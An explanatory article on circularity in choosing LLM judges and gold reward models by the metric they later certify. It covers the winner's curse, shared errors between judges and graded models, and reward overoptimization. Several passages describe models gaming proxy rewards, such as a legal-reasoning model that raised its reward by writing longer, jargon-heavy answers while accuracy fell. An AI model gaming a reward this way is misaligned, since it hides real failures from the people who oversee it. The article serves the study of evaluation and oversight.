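# Circularity when a reference judge is chosen by the metric it will later certify

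## How a model becomes the reference and what it then certifies

A reference judge is an AI model whose verdicts researchers treat as correct when they score other models or methods. They usually pick it from several candidates by some measure of performance, called the selection metric. The process becomes circular when researchers then use the judge's verdicts to decide which models or methods do well on that same metric or a similar one. This problem matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because many of the qualities it studies, such as honesty and harmlessness, have no answer key.

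Bloom, a testing tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an ordinary example. It generates conversations meant to draw out a particular behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions, and a model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking was closest to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Opus 4.1 is also the evaluator in Bloom's published comparison of 16 models on four behaviours. The comparison uses 300 transcripts for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in all, and a model's result is the share of its transcripts that score 7 or more.

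The 19,200 machine verdicts depend on 40 human labels. The circularity is mild because people, not the candidate judges, supplied the labels. Even so, Gupta and colleagues say the two leading judges probably did well partly because the team had refined its prompts using those two models' failures.

### Why researchers use a model at all

Human labels take time and money. In a typical track of the yearly search-system tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, six contractors spend two to four weeks judging which documents are relevant (Soboroff, 2024, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*). Experts are scarcer than contractors. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built an AI coach for dental hygiene students and had five models grade it; no dental hygiene expert has yet graded the responses. Some evaluations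 also produce more responses than people can grade. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in eight models, two model judges graded about five million responses.

The last difficulty is that some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly, and more money would not remove it. This problem motivated *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018).

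An oracle is a check of correctness that does not depend on any candidate judge, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Researchers who have an oracle do not need a reference judge.

### Three settings

The most common reference is an LLM judge, a large language model that researchers prompt to assess other models' output. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a function that takes one or more candidate answers and returns a score for each, a ranking, or a choice of the best.

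A reward model gives a response a single number, and developers train other models to raise that number. The usual method for training a reward model, described in *RewardBench 2* (2025), starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training adjusts the scores r so that the probability of A being preferred to B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A response that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

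Researchers studying what happens when a model is optimized against a reward score would like to keep asking people what they prefer, but that takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a gold reward model, one whose scores the experiment treats as the true reward. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

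In the debate setting, two models take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues meant the judge to be human, but in their first experiment it was already a model, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They could measure this because they had an oracle, the correct label for each image.

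### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Reward-model experiments need a way to optimize a score and a way to measure how strongly it has been optimized. The simplest optimization method is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n gives a higher score without any training.

The usual measure of how far this moves a model from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized model π and a starting model π₀,

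KL(π‖π₀) = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)], with responses y drawn from π.

It is the average logarithm of how much likelier the optimized model makes its own responses than the starting model did, and it is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula depends only on ranks. Each possible response has a rank u by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 64 this is 4.1589 − 0.9844, or 3.17 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In geometric average, the response that best-of-64 keeps is about 24 times likelier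 under best-of-64 than under the starting model.

The formula gives only an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved. In the paper's extreme example, a model with only two equally likely outputs can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, so it should suit long written answers better than one-word verdicts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses it to convert values of n from 1 to 405 into a range of 0 to 5 nats.

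### The loop

An LLM judge, a gold reward model and a debate judge can all reach their position by the same four steps.

1. **Candidates.** Researchers assemble several models that could serve as the judge. The pool may overlap with the models they want to test.
2. **Selection metric.** They score the candidates on some measure.
3. **Appointment.** They name the best scorer the reference judge, and from then on its verdicts count as correct.
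4. **Certification.** They use those verdicts to declare a model, a method or a benchmark good.

Cases differ most in the selection metric, especially in how much of it comes from outside the pool of models. *Bloom* used human labels. So did *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for models that create 3D objects and scenes. It compared three judges with human reviewers on 147 pairs of results, and the best judge, GPT-5.6-terra, agreed with the reviewers on 83%. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured which warnings AI assistants leave out once they remember that a user likes short answers. He chose two judges after each had agreed with another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 91% of verdicts over 40 archived answers. DeShong and colleagues kept a locally run judge if they could not distinguish its agreement with two commercial judges from the agreement between those two. Neither Cahyono nor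 DeShong and colleagues used human verdicts to choose a judge. A selection metric can also be task performance. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, chose as the gold reward model the one that did best under best-of-64 sampling.

Peer-ranking schemes go further and drop the outside standard. In *PRD* (2023), models review one another's answers, the reviews are weighted, and the procedure repeats until the scores converge. *PiCO* (2024) explicitly assumes that models which answer better also judge better. Its algorithm searches for reviewer weights that align with the resulting ranking of contestants, and it removes the lowest-scoring reviewers round by round until 60% of the models are gone. Because the algorithm selects the weights most consistent with the assumption, its results cannot show that the assumption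 is false, though it is plausible and may well hold for most pools of models.

Choosing a model as the reference adds no information by itself. Soboroff points out that a search system and a relevance assessor both predict which documents are relevant, so an experimenter could instead grade the assessor against the system. The experimenter decides which set of predictions to treat as the truth, and every disagreement then counts as an error in the other set.

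Certification then tends to rely on the judge where it agrees least with people, because rankings of strong models depend on pairs with close scores. In *BlenderWorld*, GPT-5.6-terra's agreement with people fell from 83% to 69% on the 70 pairs whose average scores were less than ten points apart.

### How far the choosing and the grading overlap

This circularity can cause three faults. The winning model's score may be too high (the winner's curse), its errors may become the definition of correct, and it may become impossible to show that anything is better. Which faults to expect depends on how much the selection and the certification have in common.

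All three faults are possible when a judge is chosen for its score on a set of questions and then grades other models on the same questions by the same metric. The top score is usually due partly to luck on the particular items. The judge's answers then become the answer key, mistakes included, so its own score against that key is perfect by construction. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel from search. If the top ten documents from BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, defined what is relevant, BM25 would have perfect precision on its top ten, and nobody would accept the result.

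Using the same metric on new questions removes the effect of luck on the old ones, but systematic errors remain. If the metric gives credit for length, the contest tends to select a judge that favours long answers, and that judge will favour them on new questions too. A model whose answers are better than the judge's own still loses points wherever the two disagree.

Researchers might pick a judge for its agreement with people about helpfulness and then use it to certify accuracy. This check is less independent than it looks if the judge and the models it grades learned from similar data, because they may then get the same items wrong more often than expected by chance. The judge will mark these shared mistakes as correct, so the score will seem to confirm answers that are wrong.

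*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives some evidence that judges from different developers share habits. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, yet the best of them, GPT-5.5, had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking. The study is small, and no judge can closely match annotators who disagree among themselves, so the 0.33 probably understates how good the judge is. These limitations less easily explain the high agreement between the models. DeShong and colleagues warn that in their own method, too, judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate.

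The harm depends on the reference's error rate and the gap between the models it compares, as well as on the degree of overlap. A reference that errs on one item in a hundred does little damage even under complete overlap, unless the models' scores differ by less than one percentage point.

### Problems that resemble the circle

Writers on evaluation use "circularity" in related senses. Dietz and colleagues mean that the evaluator's signal has leaked into the system being tested. The web essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* applies the word to a judging prompt that closely mirrors the prompt behind the output, so that the judge and the system have the same blind spots. Both senses concern a link between the judge and the system it grades, whereas the four-step loop links the judge to the measure that selected it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, which lists thirteen common faults, also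 has separate entries for two problems that people often confuse with the loop.

One is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. A judge chosen at random could have this bias, and a circular choice can go wrong without it, since a reward model writes no text of its own to favour. A judge also doesn't necessarily favour a related model. One of Cahyono's two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the related GPT-6 Luna. It was stricter than the other judge on every model, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna.

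The other is exploitation of a fixed judge. Gao and colleagues took their gold model from earlier work, so their results do not depend on choosing among judges. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond that point there is overoptimization, meaning that the gold score falls while the proxy score of the policy (the model being optimized) keeps rising.

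*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case from legal reasoning. During training, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. This failure requires only a flawed reward and a model optimized to raise it. Circularity in choosing a reference can cause errors even without such optimization, because a badly chosen reference can misrank answers that were finished before it was chosen.

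## Why the best-scoring candidate looks better than it is

A judge's score on a finite set of items is partly skill and partly luck. When researchers pick the judge with the highest score, they favour judges that were lucky on those items. The luck does not carry over to new items, so on average the winner scores lower on them. This is called the winner's curse, and it arises even if the metric is sound and everyone behaves honestly.

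Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate the question of which candidate looked best on the items at hand from the question of how well the chosen candidate will do on unseen items. A single reported score tends to blur the two. They have the same answer if researchers fixed their choice before looking at any data, but their answers differ once the data guide the choice.

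### The size of the overstatement

Suppose researchers test K candidate judges against known answers. Candidate k has a true accuracy a_k, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items, and a measured accuracy m_k = a_k + ε_k, where the noise ε_k has mean zero and standard deviation e. Suppose the true accuracies have mean μ and standard deviation s, the true accuracies and the noise are normally distributed, and the candidates' errors are independent. The measured accuracies then have variance σ² = s² + e², and a fraction h² = s²/σ² of that variance comes from real differences between judges.

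The highest of K draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ_K standard deviations above the mean. The value of κ_K is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner's measured accuracy therefore averages μ + σκ_K. Only part of that lead is real. A judge that measures m has an expected true accuracy of μ + h²(m − μ), so the winner's true accuracy averages μ + h²σκ_K. Subtracting one from the other gives

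expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ_K.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves a version of this that also holds when the candidates' errors are correlated.

The overstatement can also be written as e²κ_K/σ, which shows more clearly how it changes with more data. If noise is much larger than the real differences, σ is close to e, so the overstatement is about eκ_K and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. If the real differences are much larger than the noise, it is about e²κ_K/s and is inversely proportional to the number of items. The overstatement grows slowly as candidates are added.

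In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described this result as the optimizer's curse, which is why decision-makers who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples and gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors. Let W be the winner and B the truly best judge. W scored at least as high as B, and its true accuracy is no higher than B's, so W's score exceeds its true accuracy by at least as much as B's does. B's excess averages zero, because which judge is truly best doesn't depend on the measurements. W's excess therefore cannot average less than zero.

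The overstatement is worst when all the candidates are equally good, because the winner's lead is then entirely luck. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made the overstatement look too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations of noise when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the best option wins 92% of the time, and the overstatement is still 0.21 standard deviations.

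### Sixteen judges near 80% accuracy

Take 16 candidate judges whose true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the noise on N items is √(0.8 × 0.2/N), or 2.8 points with 200 validation items and 0.9 points with 2,000. The formula gives these averages:

| | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance that is real (h²) | 0.33 | 0.83 |
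| Winner's measured accuracy | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Winner's true accuracy | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Overstatement | 4.1 points | 0.65 points |

Ten times as many items cut the noise by a factor of 3.2 and the overstatement by a factor of about six.

The truly best of the 16 judges has an average accuracy of 83.5%, so sometimes picking the wrong judge in the 200-item contest also loses about 1.5 points of accuracy. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call that loss regret and show that the winner's overstatement equals the regret plus the gap between the winner's measured score and the best candidate's true value. Here that is 1.5 + 2.6 = 4.1 points.

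Correcting the scores does not usually improve the choice. If every candidate was measured with the same noise, shrinking all the scores towards the mean leaves their order unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best bet. Berman and colleagues likewise found that the uncorrected ranking limited regret best. For estimating the winner's value, the raw score worked best in their simulations when the options differed a lot, and a method that selects and evaluates on different parts of the data worked best when they were similar.

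The inflated score does harm mostly through how people use it. A team that believes its reference judge is wrong on 14% of items when the true figure is 18% will trust small differences between models more than it should. The inflated score can also make a better judge look worse. The average winner of the 200-item contest has a recorded score of 86.1% but a true accuracy of about 82%. A new judge with a true accuracy of 84% would score about 84% on fresh items, so it would look two points worse than the winner despite being two points better.

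Replacing an old judge only when a new one scores higher adds another bias. Hu and Tang consider a single challenger whose true performance is one standard deviation of noise below the incumbent's. A single measurement of the challenger is right on average. But if researchers adopt it only when it appears to win, the scores that lead to adoption overstate its performance relative to the incumbent's by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

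By the same formula, the overstatement is sometimes small. The best of *BlenderWorld*'s three judges had 83% agreement on 147 pairs, which gives noise of about 3.1 points. Even if the three judges were equally good and their errors independent, the expected overstatement would be only 2.6 points, and any real difference between them would make it smaller.

### When every candidate answers the same items

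The 16-judge example assumes independent errors, as if each judge were scored on its own random set of items. In practice, researchers score all the judges on the same set. If that set happens to be easy, every score goes up, which does not help one judge beat another.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option then looks better than it is. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias.

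The noise variance in the formula has a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each one. Only the specific part goes into h², σ and the overstatement. The shared part can still make the winner's score wrong on a particular set of items, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how much the errors of 66 image classifiers overlap on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy of about 76%, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their errors. If the 16 judges' errors were as strongly correlated, the overstatement with 200 items would fall from 4.1 points to about 2.

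Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as one reason why ImageNet held up through years of reuse. When other researchers built a new test set, scores dropped, but the models that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. The size of ImageNet's validation set must also have helped. It has 50,000 images, so the noise in a typical score is only about 0.2 points. Scores are much noisier when a judge is validated on a few hundred human labels.

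Similarity has a cost that the formula does not count: comparing one judge with another is less likely to reveal the mistakes they share.

### An experiment with loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang report the most detailed recent measurements. The candidates in their study were instructions for language models, not judges. In each round, a Qwen model saw its current instruction and four of its failures and wrote four new versions. The program scored each version on a small selection set, kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, and reused the same selection set in the next round. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by intent (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). All three have known answers, so Hu and Tang could check progress on 600 items held out from selection.

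The experiments tested main hypotheses fixed in advance, with eight repetitions in each of four combinations of model and task. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the scores the loops logged rose steadily, by 12.5 points in total, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting point, a difference within the noise.

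On TREC, though, the loops produced real gains of about 14 points with 16 selection items and 20 to 24 points with 256. So a loop can produce a real improvement even when its score is badly inflated, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much of it is real.

Hu and Tang then tried stricter rules for accepting a change, mostly with 16 selection items:

- A standard significance test (McNemar's) gave up 7 to 12 points of held-out gain on TREC compared with simply keeping the best scorer.
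- A rule that estimated each candidate's true gain with the help of an earlier pilot run ended 2.1 points behind, averaged over all four settings.
- Choosing on half of the items and requiring the winner to succeed on the other half ended 1.6 points behind.

The last two differences could be due to chance. The study could reliably detect a benefit from the pilot-based rule only if it was about three points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible. The stricter rules made better individual decisions on fresh data, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but they did not produce a better final instruction over a whole run.

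One reason may be that reusing the selection set already makes the loop less likely to accept changes. The current instruction won partly by luck on those 16 items, and each challenger has to beat that lucky score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Consistent with this, when a change was accepted against an instruction that had won an earlier round, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the formula for fresh items. The experiment did not isolate the cause.

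Auditing the reported gain did work. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

The arithmetic also applies to judges because the derivation requires only a set of candidates, a noisy score for each on a finite set of items, and a rule that picks the highest score. Ranking responses by a noisy proxy reward meets the same conditions. The 13 to 20 points do not apply to judges, because they built up over as many as 20 rounds on a tiny set, whereas researchers often choose a judge once from a fixed list.

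The first round of each loop is the closest parallel to that single choice, because nobody has reused the selection set yet. Across 72 changes accepted in first rounds, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items, and the formula, adjusted for the acceptance rule, predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. Predictions for individual settings were off by as much as six points, so the formula is more accurate for the average than for any one case.

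Judge selection can also become a loop. The *Bloom* team, for instance, refined its judging prompts using two models' failures. Researchers who rewrite a judge's prompt and keep each version that agrees better with the same human labels follow much the same procedure as Hu and Tang's program. Automatic prompt optimizers repeat this procedure faster. When Hu and Tang ran one called GEPA with 16 validation items, its validation score on Banking77 rose by 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

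### Reusing held-out data

Setting some data aside does not prevent this if researchers keep going back to it. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) examined the common machine learning practice of tuning a classifier's settings once on all the data, then splitting the same data into training and test parts to measure accuracy. On all 13 datasets, the measured error rate was 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points lower than when the settings were tuned afresh inside each split, although there were only two settings to tune. This bias was often as large as the difference between competing methods.

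They also argue that low variance is at least as important in a selection metric as being unbiased. A slightly biased metric that gives stable results can pick better models than an unbiased one whose results vary widely between samples. This is a reason to prefer a large set of decent labels to a very small set of excellent ones, at least when choosing a judge. How strongly to prefer the larger set depends on how its labels are wrong.

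Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a more extreme example in *The reusable holdout*. They generated records with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Using 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, they kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. Each attribute had only a slight chance correlation with the held-out labels, but choosing 500 of them for that correlation inflated the held-out accuracy by 13 points.

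Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each result the analyst requests, it compares the training and held-out values. If they are close, it returns the training value, which reveals very little about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out value with some noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false gain and let the analyst keep asking questions.

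The method needs a large held-out set, and in this experiment its answers could be off by about four points. That error is about as large as the overstatement in the 16-judge example, so the method would probably be little use to a team with 200 labelled verdicts. Such a team would do better to set some labels aside and use them only once.

### What fresh items leave in place

Rescoring the chosen judge on new items removes the inflation that comes from selecting on noise, but not a bias built into the metric, such as credit for length. Judge k's measured score is m_k = a_k + b_k + ε_k, where a_k is its true accuracy, b_k is the bonus it gets for sharing the metric's bias, and ε_k is noise. New items from the same source redraw ε_k but leave b_k unchanged.

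More data can even strengthen the selection for this bonus. Suppose the bonus varies among the 16 judges by 2 points, as much as their true accuracy does, and is unrelated to that accuracy. With 200 items, the winner's expected bonus is 1.8 points above the average judge's. With 2,000 items it is 2.4 points above, because noise has less effect on which judge wins. Rescoring the winner on new items would remove most of the other error but still count the bonus as accuracy.

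Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show a related failure outside language models. Researchers often use a predictive model to choose a policy, such as which city to send each refugee to, and then a predictive model to estimate how much the policy helps. Bastani and colleagues prove that training the two models on separate data does not make the estimate safe, as many assume it does, if the models are systematically wrong in similar ways. The errors that make the chosen policy look good then also appear in the evaluating model. In their simulation of refugee placement, no policy could beat random assignment, yet the standard evaluation methods reported employment gains of around 60%.

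Judge metrics also have built-in problems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of LLM judges, found that raw agreement with the labels overstated judges' ability to tell good answers from bad by tens of percentage points, because it gives credit for matches that would occur by chance. Judges' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Bias towards longer answers was small under the one pairwise rubric tested, but two judges in commercial use strongly favoured answers in one position, even though they gave almost the same verdicts when rerun (consistency above 0.95). Such a judge would probably do about as well on new items from the same benchmark in the same format, and its position bias would go unnoticed.

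## How the reference's own mistakes become the definition of correct

When a reference judge's answers serve as the answer key, a system earns a point whenever it agrees with the judge, even if both are wrong. Its score depends on how often the judge is right, how often the system is right, and how much their mistakes overlap.

### What an agreement score measures

For questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, or which of two responses is better, let a be the judge's accuracy and b the system's. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on a share ab of the questions. Let c be the actual share minus ab, which is the covariance between the judge being right and the system being right.

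The judge and the system agree when both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on ab + c of the questions. Both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b) + c, because with fixed accuracies, each extra question that both get right leaves one more that both get wrong. The sum is

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c.

If the two make mistakes independently, ab is the share of questions both get right, and (1 − a)(1 − b) is the share both get wrong. Both shares count as agreement, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. The term 2c raises agreement if the two tend to fail on the same questions and lowers it if they tend to fail on different ones.

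Suppose the judge is 80% accurate. System X is 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of the judge's. System Y is 75% accurate, and it repeats all of the judge's mistakes and adds a few of its own.

| | True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90% | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| System Y | 75% | 75% | 20% | 95% |
| The judge itself | 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
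| A perfect system | 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

X loses 18 points on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Y gains 20 points from mistakes it shares with the judge. As a result, Y scores 21 points higher than X despite being 15 points less accurate, and it also scores higher than the system that makes no mistakes.

Even a judge with 55% accuracy would score 100% when graded against its own answers. If the reference is also one of the judges being compared, it therefore always ranks first, and close copies of it rank next.

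### No system can be shown to surpass the reference

A perfect system's score equals the judge's accuracy. If the judge has accuracy a and a system has a higher accuracy b, the system can score at most 1 − (b − a), so each further improvement lowers its maximum possible score. Researchers also cannot infer a system's true accuracy from its score. With an 80% accurate judge, a score of 80% is compatible with any true accuracy from 60% to 100%.

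Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on two-answer questions, a judge's scores put systems in exactly the reverse of their true order if every system is right wherever the judge is right and also on some further questions. Real models fit this condition less neatly. When Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, supplied the answer key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

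In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect across many judges. They took the most accurate model from each provider on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and scored the other models against its answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and to underrate more accurate ones.

Soboroff argues that a search system gets the highest possible score by following the answer key exactly, so finding a relevant document missing from the key can only lower its score. A new model that improves on the model behind the key will therefore look worse than its predecessor. The argument applies to human keys too. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) calls this the limit of measurement because, if human labels are the gold standard, nobody can detect when a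 model starts to judge better than the people who wrote them.

As an exception, Soboroff allows that a judge can usefully grade systems if it has information they lack, such as human judgments on the test topics. A related exception applies when a judge grades an answer it is shown and doesn't have to produce its own, because it may recognize a correct proof that it could not have written. Dorner and colleagues describe this case with two rates: p, the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. A system that answers a fraction b of questions correctly then scores bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), and a perfect system scores p. A judge that is much better at checking than at solving can measure improvement well beyond its own ability, but it will still accept any mistake that it would have made itself and doesn't notice.

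### Similarity counts as quality

In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues published an experiment that shows how scoring against an answer key can reward resemblance rather than quality. They took documents that search systems had retrieved for a yearly test and labelled a random selection of them as relevant. When they scored the systems on those labels, the best systems ranked among the worst.

Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained why. In one year's test, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with three for each irrelevant one. Random labels therefore favoured documents that many systems had found, which rewarded systems for retrieving the same documents as the others. Excellent systems did badly because they found relevant documents that the others had missed.

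System Y benefits in the same way. It scores high because it resembles the judge, and a reader can't tell from the score whether a system is accurate or only resembles the judge.

### More items make the wrong answer more certain

Testing on new items does not remove the judge's mistakes, just as it does not remove a bias built into the selection metric. X's score will usually fall within six points of 74% with 200 questions and within 0.6 points with 20,000, but X's true accuracy is 90% in both cases. The larger test only makes researchers more confident that Y is better. To detect the error, they need information from outside the judge, such as a small set of true labels.

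Even a judge that is usually right can misrank systems. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose verdicts on a system are right 95% of the time can still misstate that system's score by five points in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only systems whose true scores differ by more than ten points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so to rank them reliably, the judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time on each model. A typical judge does better than this worst case, but researchers cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether theirs does.

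### The same fault in medicine and hiring

Two older fields have their own names for this fault. Diagnostic researchers call it incorporation bias when the test under study helps decide who counts as having the disease. If doctors see the result of a new blood test before they settle on a diagnosis, they will tend to diagnose the patients who tested positive, and the test will look more accurate than it is. QUADAS, a 2003 checklist for appraising diagnostic studies, includes a question about whether the test formed part of the reference standard. Personnel psychologists check a hiring test against a criterion, usually later job performance. They call the criterion contaminated if it reflects something other than performance, for example because supervisors knew employees' test scores when they rated them. Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor classified such biases in 1950. Both fields rely heavily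 on blinding, which hides the test result from whoever sets the standard. Blinding helps less with a reference judge, because two models can make the same mistake without either seeing the other's answer.

### When the ranking survives

For two systems with accuracies b₁ and b₂ and covariances c₁ and c₂, the gap between their scores is

(2a − 1)(b₁ − b₂) + 2(c₁ − c₂).

In the example, X gains 0.6 × 15 = 9 points from its greater accuracy, and Y gains 2 × 15 = 30 from its greater overlap with the judge, so Y leads by 21. If the two covariances were equal, the second term would be zero and the more accurate system would score higher, provided that the judge is right more than half the time. The judge could then rank the systems correctly even if all of their scores were wrong, but the gap between them would shrink to 60% of its true size, so researchers would need nearly three times as many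 questions to detect it.

Studies usually report the correlation between errors, which is c divided by √(a(1−a)b(1−b)). Equal correlations also preserve the ranking, except among the most accurate systems. If every system's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the 80% judge, scores rise with accuracy up to about 96% and then decline. At a correlation of 0.56, the decline starts at about 90%.

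The ranking is also more reliable for systems well below the judge. Most of a weak system's mistakes fall on questions that the judge gets right, so the judge marks them wrong. A system that is right half the time cannot score above 70% with this judge, even if it shares all of the judge's mistakes, so it would rank below X.

Researchers often validate a judge by showing that its ranking of many systems matches the human ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a close match is easy to achieve when the systems vary widely in quality, even if the judge can barely tell the best ones apart.

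### How often models make the same mistakes

With more than two options, a shared failure earns a point only if both models choose the same wrong option. If they do so on a share s of the questions that both get wrong, the score becomes

(ab + c) + s[(1 − a)(1 − b) + c].

For yes/no questions s is 1. At s = 0.6, Y would score 87% and X 73%, so the ranking would still be wrong.

Measured values of s are far above chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42% against 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for models that failed the same legal question, often because one wrong option was especially tempting. Such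 an option might fool people too, but when a model writes the answer key, the shared mistake counts as correct whatever its cause.

These figures compare models as answerers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity also affects models as judges. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are both accurate, so they defined

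κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes.

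The team used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Thirty-nine models answered each question both as multiple choice and in free text. The team used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

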